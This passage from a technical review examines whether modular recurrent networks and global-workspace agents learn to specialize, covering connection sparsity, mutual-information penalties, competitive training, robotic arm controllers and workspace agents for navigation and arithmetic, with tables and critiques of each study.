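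Even a single connection does not strictly force the modules to specialize. Specifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3 bits, and a connection carries a number, typically stored with 32 bits, at every step, so the other module's digit could fit through it. Specialization probably depends more on training, which rarely finds a way to send the whole digit through one connection when sending whether it is odd or even is enough.

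Béna and Goodman suggest that specialization may appear only at such extreme sparsity because the task needs very little communication. If modules had to exchange ten bits, they might specialize with more connections, or they might need so much information from each other that they never specialize. The 2025 experiments use the same odd-or-even task, so they do not show which would happen.

### Inputs, module size and time

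For the main test in 2025, Béna and Goodman reduced the modules to 25 units, which leaves 625 possible connections in each direction. The result was similar, with weak specialization even when Q was above 0.4 (fewer than about 70 connections). Accuracy on the task rose with the number of connections, so the sparsest networks were more specialized but made more errors, although they always did better than chance.

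Specialization depended on the inputs. When the two digits were often the same, specialization disappeared, because recognizing one digit gave a good guess at the other. When the modules received letters from two separate sets instead of digits from the same set, they specialized more. Learning to recognize one set helps less with recognizing the other, so a module gains less by learning both.

The effect of bandwidth also depended on which inputs each module received. When each module received a separate digit, specialization depended mostly on the number of connections. When both modules received both digits, specialization was much weaker overall and depended mainly on the modules' size. It appeared when a module was too small to recognize both digits by itself.

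Specialization was also stronger when the modules fed a common output layer than when they competed to answer. Under competition, one module often made all the decisions, which required it to identify both digits. Béna and Goodman point out that having one module decide while the other supplies context is also a kind of specialization, but their measures don't detect it. A narrow layer just before the output increased specialization, perhaps because the modules then had to do more of the processing.

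Specialization also changed while a network was running. When the images stayed the same and the modules had many connections between them, specialization fell sharply as soon as the modules began to communicate and then stayed level. When Béna and Goodman added fresh noise to the images at every step, specialization kept falling, presumably because each exchange brought new information about the digits.

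In another version, the digits appeared at random times. While only one digit was visible, both modules came to represent it. Once the second appeared, each module increasingly represented its own digit, and then specialization declined again. These changes happened faster in networks with more connections. Measuring only at the last step could therefore miss specialization that had existed for most of the sequence.

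### Penalizing shared information

If limiting the connections does not reliably make modules specialize, a designer can instead penalize the modules for holding the same information. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) did this with a single recurrent network of 40 units in *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*. They divided the units into two equal groups but kept all the connections.

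The network had to remember two independent bits. Brief pulses on four input channels switched each bit on or off, and the network had to hold the latest values until the next pulse. The inputs did not indicate which group should store which bit.

Mutual information measures how much the state of one group reveals about the state of the other. If each bit is equally likely to be on or off and both groups store both bits, they share two bits of information. If each group stores a different one, they share none. Training minimized

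task error + λ₁ × weight penalty + λ₂ × estimated mutual information

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties, and the weight penalty discourages large weights.

A second network makes the estimate by comparing real pairs of group states, recorded at the same moment, with randomly shuffled pairs. The better it can distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones, the more information the groups must share. The estimate is a lower bound, so a low value can also mean that the second network failed to detect some of the shared information.

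To measure specialization, Tomoda and colleagues compared how strongly each unit's activity correlated with each of the two outputs. Their index is 1 if each group correlates with only its own output and 0 if neither group has a preference. Over 20 runs it averaged 0.623 with the penalty and 0.072 without it. The penalty did not noticeably harm performance. The error was 0.146 with it and 0.166 without it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

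The wiring changed much less. Structural modularity (Q) averaged only 0.114, meaning connections between the groups were about 60% as strong as those within them. Béna and Goodman's networks had shown almost no specialization at a Q of 0.35. Sparse connections are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for specialization.

In a second task, Tomoda and colleagues trained a network of GRU units to separate two chaotic signals that had been added together. When they removed the penalty on large weights but kept the one on mutual information, structural modularity was only 0.013, yet the specialization index was 0.460. In both tasks, the groups' activity separated before their wiring did.

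However, the method often fails to divide the work between the groups. In half of the memory runs, structural modularity stayed below 0.1. In the example Tomoda and colleagues show from these runs, one group handles both bits while the other produces mostly noise, although they say the networks still specialized. Such a network would score close to 0 on their own index. A group that stores nothing shares no information, so it avoids the penalty as well as a useful specialist does.

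These experiments do not support the idea that a narrow channel produces specialists, because the penalty rewards independence directly. The method also suits tasks whose parts are independent. In Béna and Goodman's task, both modules need to represent whether each digit is odd or even, so they have to share two bits. A strong penalty would push the network away from the right answer.

### Two controllers for two arms

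*Learning Functional Specialisation for Bimanual Robotic Control* (Li, Kuhlmann and colleagues, October 2026) trained two recurrent modules to control a simulated pair of arms. One hand follows a moving target while the other stays in place against a push. Each module has 64 GRU units, receives sensory information from both arms, and reads the other module's state after a fixed delay. Each module can move both arms, but it has four times as much weight on the opposite arm as on the arm on its own side, much as each half of the human brain mainly controls the opposite hand.

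Li and colleagues varied which errors trained each module and whether the hands swapped roles. With separate objectives, tracking errors trained only the left module and holding errors trained only the right one. With shared objectives, both kinds of error trained both modules. The right hand either always tracked the target or swapped roles with the left hand in half of the trials. The researchers trained each of the four combinations five times under 64 conditions, which covered four delays, four levels of muscle noise and four penalties for using energy.

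Specialization was measured by how much each unit's activity changed with the speed of the target and with the force of the push. Each unit's preference ranges from −1, for the push only, to 1, for the target only. Role alignment is half the difference between the left and right modules' average preferences. Functional separation is calculated by ranking the units in each module by preference and averaging the gaps between units of the same rank.

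| Training | Success | Success with hands reversed | Role alignment | Functional separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate objectives, fixed roles | 81.33% | 0.87% | 0.081 | 0.190 |
| Shared objectives, fixed roles | 71.10% | 1.28% | 0.029 | 0.120 |
| Separate objectives, swapped roles | 28.03% | 1.07% | −0.0004 | 0.133 |
| Shared objectives, swapped roles | 41.36% | 39.85% | 0.035 | 0.118 |

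The networks in the first row specialized most and succeeded most often. But the specialization was slight, since a role alignment of 0.081 could come from average preferences of 0.08 in one module and −0.08 in the other. Separate objectives alone did not produce the specialization, because role alignment fell to zero when the hands swapped roles, even though each module still trained on only one kind of error.

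Small differences between the modules still affected performance. In the first-row networks, Li and colleagues weakened all of one module's outputs by 5%. Weakening the left module's outputs lowered tracking success by 20 percentage points and holding success by 7. For the right module, the losses were 11 and 20 points. This pattern is not a clean measure of specialization because part of it comes from the fixed weighting toward opposite arms, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

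Success falls sharply in both rows when the hands switch roles, even though specialization was much weaker in the second row. The drop therefore doesn't show that specialization makes a network inflexible. Neither group had practiced the reversed roles, which may explain most of the loss.

### Delay is not bandwidth

Averaged over all four kinds of training, success rose steadily with the communication delay, while specialization fell and then recovered.

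| Delay | Success | Role alignment | Functional separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.38% | 0.0502 | 0.1533 |
| 50 ms | 53.57% | 0.0312 | 0.1329 |
| 100 ms | 56.32% | 0.0217 | 0.1280 |
| 200 ms | 61.55% | 0.0416 | 0.1473 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, the gains in success were significant at delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds, but the fall in specialization was significant only at 100 milliseconds. With a 100-millisecond delay, the networks did better at the task than with no delay even though their modules were less specialized, so a clearer division of labor does not explain the improvement.

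The study varied the delay between the modules but not the bandwidth. Each module always read the other's full state through the same kind of learned connection. A 200-millisecond delay takes up 20 of the 100 steps in a trial, so fewer messages arrive in total, but the amount that can pass in one step stays the same. The results therefore cannot show whether a narrower channel would have made the controllers specialize.

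The October study also didn't include controllers without communication, but an earlier study by the same group did. *Communication in modular robotic motor control* (Li, Kuhlmann and colleagues, August 2026) tested a similar pair of modules on reaching for a target and holding a position. The table gives success rates for the arms working one at a time and together.

| Controller | Weights | One arm at a time | Both arms together |
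|---|---|---|---|
| Two modules, delayed messages | 78,092 | 88.81% | 83.48% |
| Two modules, no added delay | 78,092 | 77.53% | 66.15% |
| Two modules, no messages | 69,900 | 87.59% | 78.41% |
| Two modules, each rereading its own state | 78,092 | 78.13% | – |
| One network of 128 units | 69,900 | 68.91% | 48.00% |

Splitting the network in two helped far more than letting the halves communicate. Delayed messages did not significantly raise success when one arm worked at a time, although they cut the error in the hand's final position by about 27%. When both arms had to work together, delayed messages helped more, raising success by five points. Messages with no added delay led to worse results than no messages.

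Li and colleagues suggest that a delay keeps the modules from depending too closely on each other's momentary state. Alternatively, an extra connection from the previous time step may simply make these networks harder to train, whichever module it comes from. The controller whose modules reread their own states exchanged no messages, yet it did almost as badly as the one with undelayed messages.

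Training may also have treated old messages differently, because in the August study it traced errors back through only 10 time steps. If that limit applied to stored messages, a module whose messages arrived 10 or 20 steps later received no learning signal through them. The other module would have had to use whatever its partner's state happened to contain. This cannot fully explain the benefit of the delay, since a delay of five steps helped almost as much.

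The August study also varied bandwidth only by switching the channel on or off. When messages arrived without delay, the modules shifted slightly toward controlling opposite arms, but Li and colleagues did not take this as evidence of stable specialization.

### From two networks to a workspace

Béna and Goodman's threshold is loosely comparable to the size of a workspace. At 1% of the possible connections, a module of 100 units has 100 outgoing connections, which could carry its entire state if each came from a different unit. Specialization begins to rise only below 1%. The workspace that Goyal and colleagues used with RIMs appears to hold 128 numbers, while each module has 85. By this standard, the workspace may be too wide to make modules specialize by itself, but six modules share it, so it is narrower in practice than the comparison suggests.

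In RIMs, with or without a workspace, every module can usually attend to the whole input, so Béna and Goodman's networks with shared inputs are the closer match. In those networks, module size mattered more than the number of connections, so shrinking the modules of a workspace network might do more for specialization than removing slots. Competition for the input could weaken this parallel, because a module that rarely wins receives less of the input than the others.

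A pair of modules also leaves out much of what a workspace does. Each module can send messages only to the other, and neither has to compete with a third to send one. In a workspace, attention can also change which module sends from step to step, whereas Béna and Goodman's connections are fixed once training ends. When modules in their networks compete to answer, one can come to dominate, and the same might happen in a workspace if one module keeps winning write access.

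With the narrowest channels, specialization in the two-module networks was highest (one connection), but the division of balls in the slot sweep was worst (two slots). A likely reason is that Béna and Goodman fixed the division in advance by giving each module its own digit, while SCOFF's object files must divide the balls among themselves and may need to communicate to do so.

The mutual-information penalty could in principle apply to a network with a workspace. But *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization* (Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti, 2025), an earlier version of their paper, leaves networks with more than two groups to future research. Ten modules form 45 pairs, and penalizing each pair would still miss information that only three or more modules hold jointly. The penalty would also penalize every broadcast, since a broadcast is meant to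 give all the modules the same information.

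## Tasks with a known division of labour

Béna and Goodman largely fixed the division of labour in advance, whereas RIMs and workspace networks have to learn one. For bouncing balls, the right division is not obvious. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) avoided this problem by generating data from a fixed set of rules and giving the network one module per rule. They trained about 20,000 networks to find out whether training on the task alone leads each module to learn a different rule.

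### Data that switches between rules

In the recurrent version of the task, a hidden state s produces the data and changes at every step n:

sₙ = A_c sₙ₋₁ + B_c xₙ

yₙ = w·sₙ

Here xₙ is a random input of 32 numbers, c is the number of the rule that applies at this step, and the matrices A_c and B_c define that rule. The vector w turns the state into a single number. The rule changes at random from step to step, and all rules are equally likely. The network receives the inputs and the rule numbers and must predict either yₙ (regression) or only its sign (classification).

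Suppose the state and the input are single numbers. Rule 1 halves the state and adds the input, while rule 2 reverses the state's sign and adds twice the input. If the state is 4 and the input is 1, rule 1 gives 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3 and rule 2 gives −4 + 2 = −2. Two modules divide this work perfectly if each learns one rule and the network always uses the module whose rule applies.

Specialization should be easy here because the network receives the rule number at every step, whereas a network that watches a video has to work out which process is under way.

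### Four networks

Mittal and colleagues compared four networks with about the same total number of weights. They differ in how they choose between modules.

| Network | How it sets the modules' weights |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | It has no modules, only one large LSTM |
| Modular | Each module scores itself, using the input and the rule number |
| Label-only | A small separate network sets the weights from the rule number alone |
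| Oracle | The module assigned to the current rule gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0 |

In the networks with modules, each module is an LSTM, and the network's output is the weighted sum of the modules' outputs. The modular and label-only networks use soft selection. If both modules in the example have a weight of 0.5, the network predicts 0.5, which is wrong under either rule.

With enough units, the monolithic network can compute anything the modular one can. The modular network can compute anything the label-only one can, and the label-only network can compute anything the oracle can. So when the oracle does better, the others have failed to learn a solution they could have computed.

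### Measuring collapse and specialization

A modular network collapses when it leaves some modules largely unused, so that others have to cover several rules. If p(m) is the average weight of module m and R is the number of rules and modules, the two measures of collapse are

average collapse = R/(R − 1) × sum over modules of max(0, 1/R − p(m))

worst collapse = 1 − R × (smallest p(m))

Three further measures describe specialization, and for these too a lower score is better:

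- Alignment starts from a table of the weight that each module receives under each rule. It is the distance to the nearest table in which every rule has one module to itself.
- Inverse mutual information is 1 − I/log R, where I is the mutual information between the rule and the selected module.
- Adaptation tests what happens when some rules become more common than others. It ranks the rules by frequency and the modules by average weight, then adds up the differences between frequencies and weights of the same rank. The final score averages this over many sets of frequencies.

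Suppose a network with four rules has learned the following weights.

| | Module A | Module B | Module C | Module D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rule 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The average weights are 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0.5. Only module C falls below its equal share, so average collapse is 4/3 × 0.25 = 0.33, and worst collapse is 1. Moving rule 4 to module C would give each rule its own module. This changes one of the four rows, so alignment is 0.25 if the distance is divided by its largest possible value. The selected module provides 1.5 of a possible 2 bits of information about the rule, so inverse mutual information is also 0.25.

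The next table compares this collapsed network with two others. The blurred network gives each rule's own module a weight of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each. The even network always gives every module a weight of 0.25. For adaptation, the rules occur 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time.

| Network | Average collapse | Worst collapse | Alignment | Inverse mutual information | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
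| Collapsed | 0.33 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Blurred | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Even | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.40 |

The collapsed and blurred networks score about equally on alignment, but the collapsed one scores much higher on inverse mutual information. The even network neither collapses nor specializes, yet it scores higher than the collapsed one on adaptation, so adaptation alone is a poor measure of specialization.

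All five measures depend only on the selection weights, so they cannot show whether a module that the network uses only for rule 1 has also learned rule 2.

### How far training falls short

The table shows how often each recurrent network had the best result. Each row covers 125 comparisons, one for each combination of five rule counts (from 2 to 32), five network sizes and five sets of rules. The training sequences had 10 steps, while the changed data had 30 steps and more variable inputs.

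| Task | Oracle | Label-only | Modular | Monolithic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, familiar data | 64.8% | 32.0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Classification, changed data | 60.8% | 39.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Regression, familiar data | 77.6% | 18.4% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Regression, changed data | 60.8% | 20.0% | 1.6% | 17.6% |

The ordinary modular network almost never performed best. In a direct comparison on familiar data, it beat the monolithic network in 54.4% of classification cases but only 13.6% of regression cases. On changed data, the regression figure fell to 5.6%.

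In Mittal and colleagues' experiments on recurrent regression, dividing the network into modules and leaving the rest to training usually made the results worse. They conclude that modular networks generally outperform monolithic ones by a small margin, and across all their experiments the modular network won 59.6% of direct comparisons on familiar data. That figure includes feedforward and attention networks, which did better than the recurrent ones.

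These percentages measure only how often a network won. How much specialization helps depends on the number of rules. With two rules, the recurrent networks' classification errors on familiar data were all around 1% or 2%, so specialization had little to improve. With 32 rules, they ranged from roughly 5% to 25%. Mittal and colleagues report that perfect specialization helps substantially when there are many rules, but that a monolithic network often does as well or better when there are few.

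Training also finds the right division less often as the number of rules grows. Averaged over all architectures, both collapse and specialization got worse with more rules. Even the label-only network collapsed, although it only had to learn which module to use for each rule number.

Module size could explain part of this trend. Because the total number of weights was fixed, a network with 32 modules had much smaller modules than a network with two. The experiments also used only soft selection, so the results may not carry over to the harder selection in RIMs. Mittal and colleagues leave hard selection to future work.

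*A Context-aware Gated Convex Mixtures of LSTM Experts for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026) supports the idea that choosing between specialists is easier than creating them. When LSTM modules trained together on all of a system's operating regimes, they tended to become generalists. In another experiment, each module trained on its own regime and then stayed fixed. A learned selector then made much smaller errors than a rule that adjusted the weight given to each module in response to recent errors, including just after the regime changed.

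### Mixing outputs is not communication

The network in this benchmark mixes its modules' outputs, but the modules do not send each other messages. With no communication between modules to restrict, the experiments cannot show whether a shared workspace would improve the division of labour. They do show that a modular architecture and a task with matching parts are not enough to produce that division.

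In the recurrent case, all the rules act on the same state, so a module that knows only rule 1 needs the result of the previous step, which probably followed another rule. The paper's description does not specify whether every module continues from the mixed state. If they do, the modules share a channel as wide as the state. If each module keeps a private state, it has to follow all the rules to stay up to date, so even the oracle's modules are not true specialists.

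### Competition as a training objective

Mittal and colleagues suggest adding something to the architecture or training to encourage specialization. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) does this with feedforward image classifiers. It divides a layer of 512 units into four modules. For each image, the module with the strongest total activity stays on and the other three output zero.

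A softmax over the modules' activity gives each image a set of selection probabilities q. Training adds the following term to the classification error, multiplied by 0.1:

average entropy of q for each image − entropy of the average q

Entropy is low when one module has nearly all the probability and high when it is spread evenly across the modules. The first part therefore rewards a clear choice for each image, and the second rewards using all the modules across many images.

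With two images and two modules, the term is 0.33 − 0.33 = 0 if the modules' probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 for both images. It is also zero, 0.69 − 0.69, if the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 for both. If they are 0.9 and 0.1 for one image and 0.1 and 0.9 for the other, the term is 0.33 − 0.69 = −0.37 after rounding. Training minimizes this term, so it favors sending the images to different modules over sending both to the same module or leaving the probabilities even. The term does not use the image labels, so it does not determine which images go to which module.

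*MODE* (2025), which models systems with several laws of motion, needed similar terms because its selector otherwise tended to settle on equal probabilities for every module.

Rossigneux and Haroun tested their method on 100 classes of photographs. They compared it with an ordinary network and with a clustered network, in which a penalty discourages connections between modules. The table gives accuracy and the mutual information between an image's class and its most active module. With four modules, the mutual information is at most 1.39.

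| Network | Accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.77% | 0.036 |
| Clustered | 57.67% | 0.049 |
| Competitive | 57.84% | 0.649 |

Competition led to far more specialized use of the modules but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Related classes, such as different breeds of dog, went to the same module about three times as often as expected by chance. Rossigneux and Haroun also tested a learned selector, trained jointly with the classifier and with standard balancing terms. With four modules, it was about as accurate as the competitive method, but it was less accurate with more modules. With 16, its accuracy was 51.0%, compared with 56.8% for the competitive method.

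However, the results of an ablation test were less impressive. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module it used most, then switched off one module at a time. In the layer from the table, the competitive network's accuracy fell by 11.0 percentage points more on a module's own classes than on the rest, compared with 10.6 points in the ordinary network. The competitive network had a clear advantage only in the next layer, where the difference was 18.2 points, compared with 6.8 in the ordinary network. These figures come from a single training run of each network. They suggest that a large increase in mutual information does not necessarily make a module much more important to its own classes.

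Using the modules more evenly does not guarantee better results either. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a fix that spread a network's inputs over more modules. Accuracy was 66.5% without the fix and 67.8% with it, a difference well within the variation between runs. The paper suggests that using more modules did not help because they were not learning complementary functions.

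### Competition and bandwidth

Of these networks, the clustered one is most like a network with a narrow channel, because its penalty discourages connections between modules. It showed almost no specialization when measured by mutual information. This fits Béna and Goodman's finding that a network's wiring can be quite modular without the network being specialized, although the penalty may not have made the connections sparse enough to meet their threshold.

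Competition also limits bandwidth in this design, since the next layer receives the output of only one of the four modules. Rossigneux and Haroun trained another version with the same competitive objective but kept all the modules active. Its selection probabilities still became specialized by class, so the objective can produce this specialization without a narrower channel. But those modules did not work reliably when the researchers later activated only one at a time. They had probably come to depend on each other, as in RIMs with many active modules.

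These results suggest that competition could contribute more to specialization than limited bandwidth does, at least when training also rewards balanced use. They are only indirect evidence about a workspace, because they come from image classifiers without recurrent modules or messages over time. The balance term also suits only tasks that need every module about equally often, such as classifying photographs from equally common classes. It does not suit a module that detects a rare danger and should seldom win the competition.

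The number of slots affects both bandwidth and competition, because more slots let more modules' messages through. To separate the two effects, a researcher could keep the number of slots fixed and add the competitive objective to the contest for write access. Mittal and colleagues' rule-switching data would suit this test, since the correct module for each step is known up to a relabeling of the modules.

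## Agents built around a recurrent workspace

The modules in Mittal and colleagues' experiments rarely learned the right division of labor through training alone. Two other systems avoid this problem because their designers gave each module its role, either by hand or through its input. One is an agent that navigates buildings by sight and sound, and the other is a network that adds digits by counting up. Experiments with these systems therefore test how well a workspace coordinates existing specialists, not whether a narrow channel makes modules specialize.

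### Navigating by sight and sound

Dossa, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2024), in *Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent*, trained agents to find a sounding object, such as a dripping sink or a crackling fireplace, in 3D scans of real buildings. The object belongs to one of 21 categories. Its sound begins when the search does and lasts for a variable time, so the agent may have to remember what it heard and finish the search by sight. At each step the agent moves forward, turns left, turns right or stops.

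The agent has one sensory module for camera images and one for sound, each with its own GRU. A central GRU holds the working memory m, which serves as the workspace. If v and s are the states of the vision and sound modules, one time step is

vₜ = GRU_v(vₜ₋₁, imageₜ, mₜ₋₁)

sₜ = GRU_s(sₜ₋₁, soundₜ, mₜ₋₁)

(v*, s*, m*) = attention(vₜ, sₜ, mₜ₋₁)

mₜ = GRU_m(m*, v*, s*)

The broadcast happens in the first two lines, where both sensory modules read the previous working memory. Then vₜ, sₜ and mₜ₋₁ each produce a query and read from all three vectors and a null vector, as in RIMs. The central GRU starts from m* rather than mₜ₋₁ and takes v* and s* as inputs. A policy network chooses the action from mₜ.

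Suppose a sink starts to drip, and each vector has a single number as its value: 0.1 for vision, 0.8 for sound and 0.4 for the old memory. If the memory's query gives them weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.05, with the last 0.05 on the null vector, then

m* = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.60

If the central GRU keeps half of the 0.60 and adds half of a new candidate value of 0.9, the working memory becomes 0.75. Only 0.02 of the 0.60 comes directly from the old memory, and anything else the agent remembers has to arrive through the sensory modules.

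To keep training stable, Dossa and colleagues blocked the learning signal from the sensory modules to the previous working memory. The sensory modules could learn to use the broadcast, but training never adjusted the memory to make the broadcast more useful to them.

### Which memory sizes benefited

The baseline agent has the same three GRUs but no attention and no broadcast to the sensory modules. Both kinds of agent learned by imitating a program that knew the correct route, using 500,000 recorded steps. Dossa and colleagues tested working memories of 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 numbers, with five runs for each.

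The workspace agent succeeded in about 80% of episodes at every size except 256, where some runs did poorly. The baseline reached a little over 60% and was less stable. The workspace helped at the smaller sizes, apparently up to 128, but had no clear advantage at 256 or 512, where the baseline became competitive. The paper gives the scores for each size only in a chart.

Differences in training may explain part of this pattern. Dossa and colleagues tuned the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights, separately for every agent and size.

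| Working-memory size | Baseline learning rate | Workspace learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.0035 | 0.0012 |
| 64 | 0.0029 | 0.0019 |
| 128 | 0.0031 | 0.0003 |
| 256 | 0.0026 | 0.0045 |
| 512 | 0.0004 | 0.0012 |

At the three smallest sizes, where the baseline struggled, its learning rate was 1.5 to 10 times that of the workspace agent. At size 256, where some workspace runs did poorly, the workspace agent had the highest rate in the table. The baseline's rate was lowest at 512, one of the sizes where it caught up. High learning rates can make training unstable, and the tuning runs were only half as long as the final ones. Dossa and colleagues suspect that this is why performance sometimes fell in the second half of training. Running both agents at several shared learning rates would show how much of the advantage comes from the architecture.

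The comparison also removes attention and the broadcast together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

Shrinking the workspace from 512 numbers to 32 did not noticeably reduce success, but this task probably doesn't need much capacity. Specifying one of 21 categories takes only 4.4 bits, whereas 32 numbers at 32 bits each can hold 1,024 bits. Dossa and colleagues conclude that the task is not an adequate test of working-memory capacity.

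### What the navigation agent attended to

The size of the workspace had a clearer effect on attention. In agents with a small working memory, the memory's query mixed vision and sound, and the mixture changed during an episode. In agents with a larger memory, attention became nearly all-or-nothing and changed less. In those with the largest, it settled at the start of the episode and then stayed the same. Dossa and colleagues suggest that a small workspace forces an agent to select information dynamically.

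This makes the smaller agents harder to trace in one respect, because an observer cannot attribute what enters the memory to a single sense. Even when an agent attends only to vision, the information may not be visual, because the vision module has already read the previous working memory, which may contain something the agent heard. The patterns also differed between training runs for agents of the same size, so an observer would have to study each agent separately.

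On average, the sound query attended mostly to vision and the vision query mostly to sound, with little attention going to the previous working memory or the null vector. Dossa and colleagues therefore examined the sensory modules and found larger weights on the previous working memory than on the current image or sound, after adjusting for the typical size of each input. They conclude that the agents use the broadcast to carry information through time. This is plausible, but they did not test it by altering the broadcast.

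Classifiers trained on the working memory could reliably identify the target's category while the sound was playing. When the sound stopped, their accuracy dropped abruptly for both the workspace agent and the baseline. This counts against the idea that the workspace would sustain the information. An agent could still succeed if it had stored the target's direction rather than its category, or if it was already close enough to see the object.

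### A task that needs more capacity

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, used a task in which the agent needs the workspace. The agent moves through a small grid world, sees two brief cues, and later has to report both. It has a GRU and a workspace of four slots with 16 numbers each. Phua sent the cues only to the workspace, so they could not bypass it through the kind of alternative route that complicates the results for RIMs with a workspace.

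The agents reported both cues correctly in 99.5% of episodes with four slots, 28.1% with two, and 0% with no slots. An ordinary GRU agent performed near chance, but it had no access to the cues, so its result is not evidence that a workspace is better than ordinary recurrent memory.

The modules in this agent do not compete to write. Each new message goes into the first empty slot or, when all the slots are full, overwrites one fixed slot. Two slots would therefore be enough to hold two cues if nothing else entered them. In a separate test with distractors, a cue survived four distractors when the agent had four slots, but was lost by the second distractor when it had two. Phua also removed the slots after training, so agents trained with two slots from the start might do better.

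The broadcast was also fragile. Adding noise to the slots cut accuracy from 100% to 75%, even though the noise's standard deviation was only 4% of the signal's. Training with noise did not help, but rounding the messages, as Liu and colleagues did, might. Another agent, which had a different training objective and an added module that monitored the workspace, still scored above 80% with noise at 50%. It stayed robust even when Phua switched that module off, so the module's output alone does not explain the improvement.

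### Adding digits by routing

Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, built a network that adds two numbers by starting from one of them and counting up. It has input, increment and output modules. An LSTM called the router opens and closes each module's gate.

When the agent computes 3 + 2, its router receives the 3 as an instruction and its input module receives the 2. The correct sequence of routing choices follows.

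| Step | Module selected | Workspace before | Workspace after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Input | Empty | 2 |
| 2 | Increment | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | Increment | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | Increment | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | Output | 5 | 5 |

The output module reads the 5 and writes it back to the workspace, so the answer stays there as long as the router keeps selecting that module. Adding n takes n + 2 steps. The network outputs only the last digit of the sum, so 3 + 9 produces 2.

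The three gates are positive numbers that add up to 1, which means the router could in principle blend the modules. The equations discourage this for the increment module. If its gate is g and the workspace holds w, its contribution to the new workspace is

g × increment(g × w)

In the simpler version of the network, incrementing only changes the position of the digit's signal, so each increment multiplies the signal's strength by g², where g is the gate value. With a gate value of 0.9, the signal falls to 53% of its original strength after three increments and to 15% after nine. Training therefore favors opening one gate almost completely, so the gates show which module acted at each step.

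The router opens gates based only on the instruction, not on the contents of the workspace, so it opens the same gates for 3 + 2 as for 3 + 6. In RIMs with a workspace, modules compete for slots based on what they contain, but the modules here do not compete for access in this way.

### Which parts the network learned

Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen built two versions. One represents each digit as a list of ten numbers, with a 1 in the digit's position and 0 everywhere else. The other receives the second number as an MNIST image.

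| Part | Digit-list version | Image version |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Copies the list, by design | Trained in advance, then frozen |
| Increment | Shifts the list by one position, by design | Trained with the correct routing supplied |
| Output | Copies the workspace, by design | Trained in advance, then frozen |
| Router | Learned | Learned last |

In the digit-list version, the router is the only part that learned anything. It reached 100% accuracy on the test sums.

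The image version reached 90.0%. In this version too, the supplied routing largely determined the increment module's function, although the module learned its weights from examples. When the instruction is 1, the routing uses this module exactly once between input and output, so the error is lowest if the module adds one.

Because the roles are known, the computation is easy to follow. For 9 + 0, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen decoded the workspace into images and saw the digit rise from 0 to 9 before the router selected the output. The router then often kept incrementing, which filled the workspace with meaningless images. These images did not reach the output, but an observer reading only the workspace could mistake them for part of the computation.

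### Unseen sums

To test generalization, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen left some instructions out of training. For example, the network learned to add the numbers from 1 to 7 and then had to add 8 or 9. They compared the digit-list version with an LSTM and a Transformer that had no separate modules. The workspace network did significantly better in every condition except adding 8 after training on 1 to 7. The paper shows the scores only in a chart.

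It also says that the workspace network has fewer parameters, without giving the counts. Assuming standard implementations, the layer sizes it lists imply roughly the following counts.

| Network | Layers | Units per layer | Estimated learned parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace network (router only) | 1 | 128 | 67,000 |
| Transformer | 3 | 64 | 150,000 |
| LSTM | 4 | 96 | 266,000 |

The workspace network had a perfect built-in increment module, so its router only had to learn how many times to use it, while the LSTM and the Transformer had to learn addition from examples. The comparison is therefore uneven, although the workspace network's better results are not due to a larger size. A fairer test would give an ordinary LSTM the same module, or test the image version, whose increment module is learned, on unseen instructions.

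The training objective also favored memorization in the baselines. It averages the error over 20 time steps, so a network that answers immediately gets a lower error than one that counts first. Only the baselines can answer immediately, because in the workspace network the second number has to pass through the workspace. The baselines' internal states barely changed over time, which suggests they had memorized the sums. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen say they are exploring objectives that encourage networks to take several steps.

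The experiment is good evidence that a small recurrent controller can learn to chain known operations and apply the procedure to new cases, but much weaker evidence that the workspace itself improves generalization.

### Selectors and controllers in 2026

A newer system from VanRullen's group weights modules by their content. Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, trained a workspace to combine images, text and lists of attributes describing simple shapes. They then froze it and trained a small selector to ignore noisy sources. The selector computes a query from an equal blend of all the sources and compares it with a key from each. The resulting weights determine how much each source contributes to the workspace.

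After training on one classification task, the selector also worked on four others without retraining. In another test, one source was always noisy during training but could be the only clean one during testing. Accuracy fell by less than five percent, so the selector had learned something general about noise rather than which sources were usually clean.

The selector has 4,544 parameters, compared with 92,578 and 113,340 in two rival systems that trained all their parts on the noisy data. However, the classifiers add 64,220, and the system has about 100,000 more frozen parameters than its rivals, presumably in the workspace. The design therefore reduces only the number of parameters trained to adapt the system to noise.

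*Insect-inspired modular architectures* (2026) uses a recurrent controller, a GRU "command center", to send the same command to four modules with hand-assigned roles. The modules propose actions for stabilizing, avoiding, approaching and exploring, and an arbiter blends these proposals into a single action.

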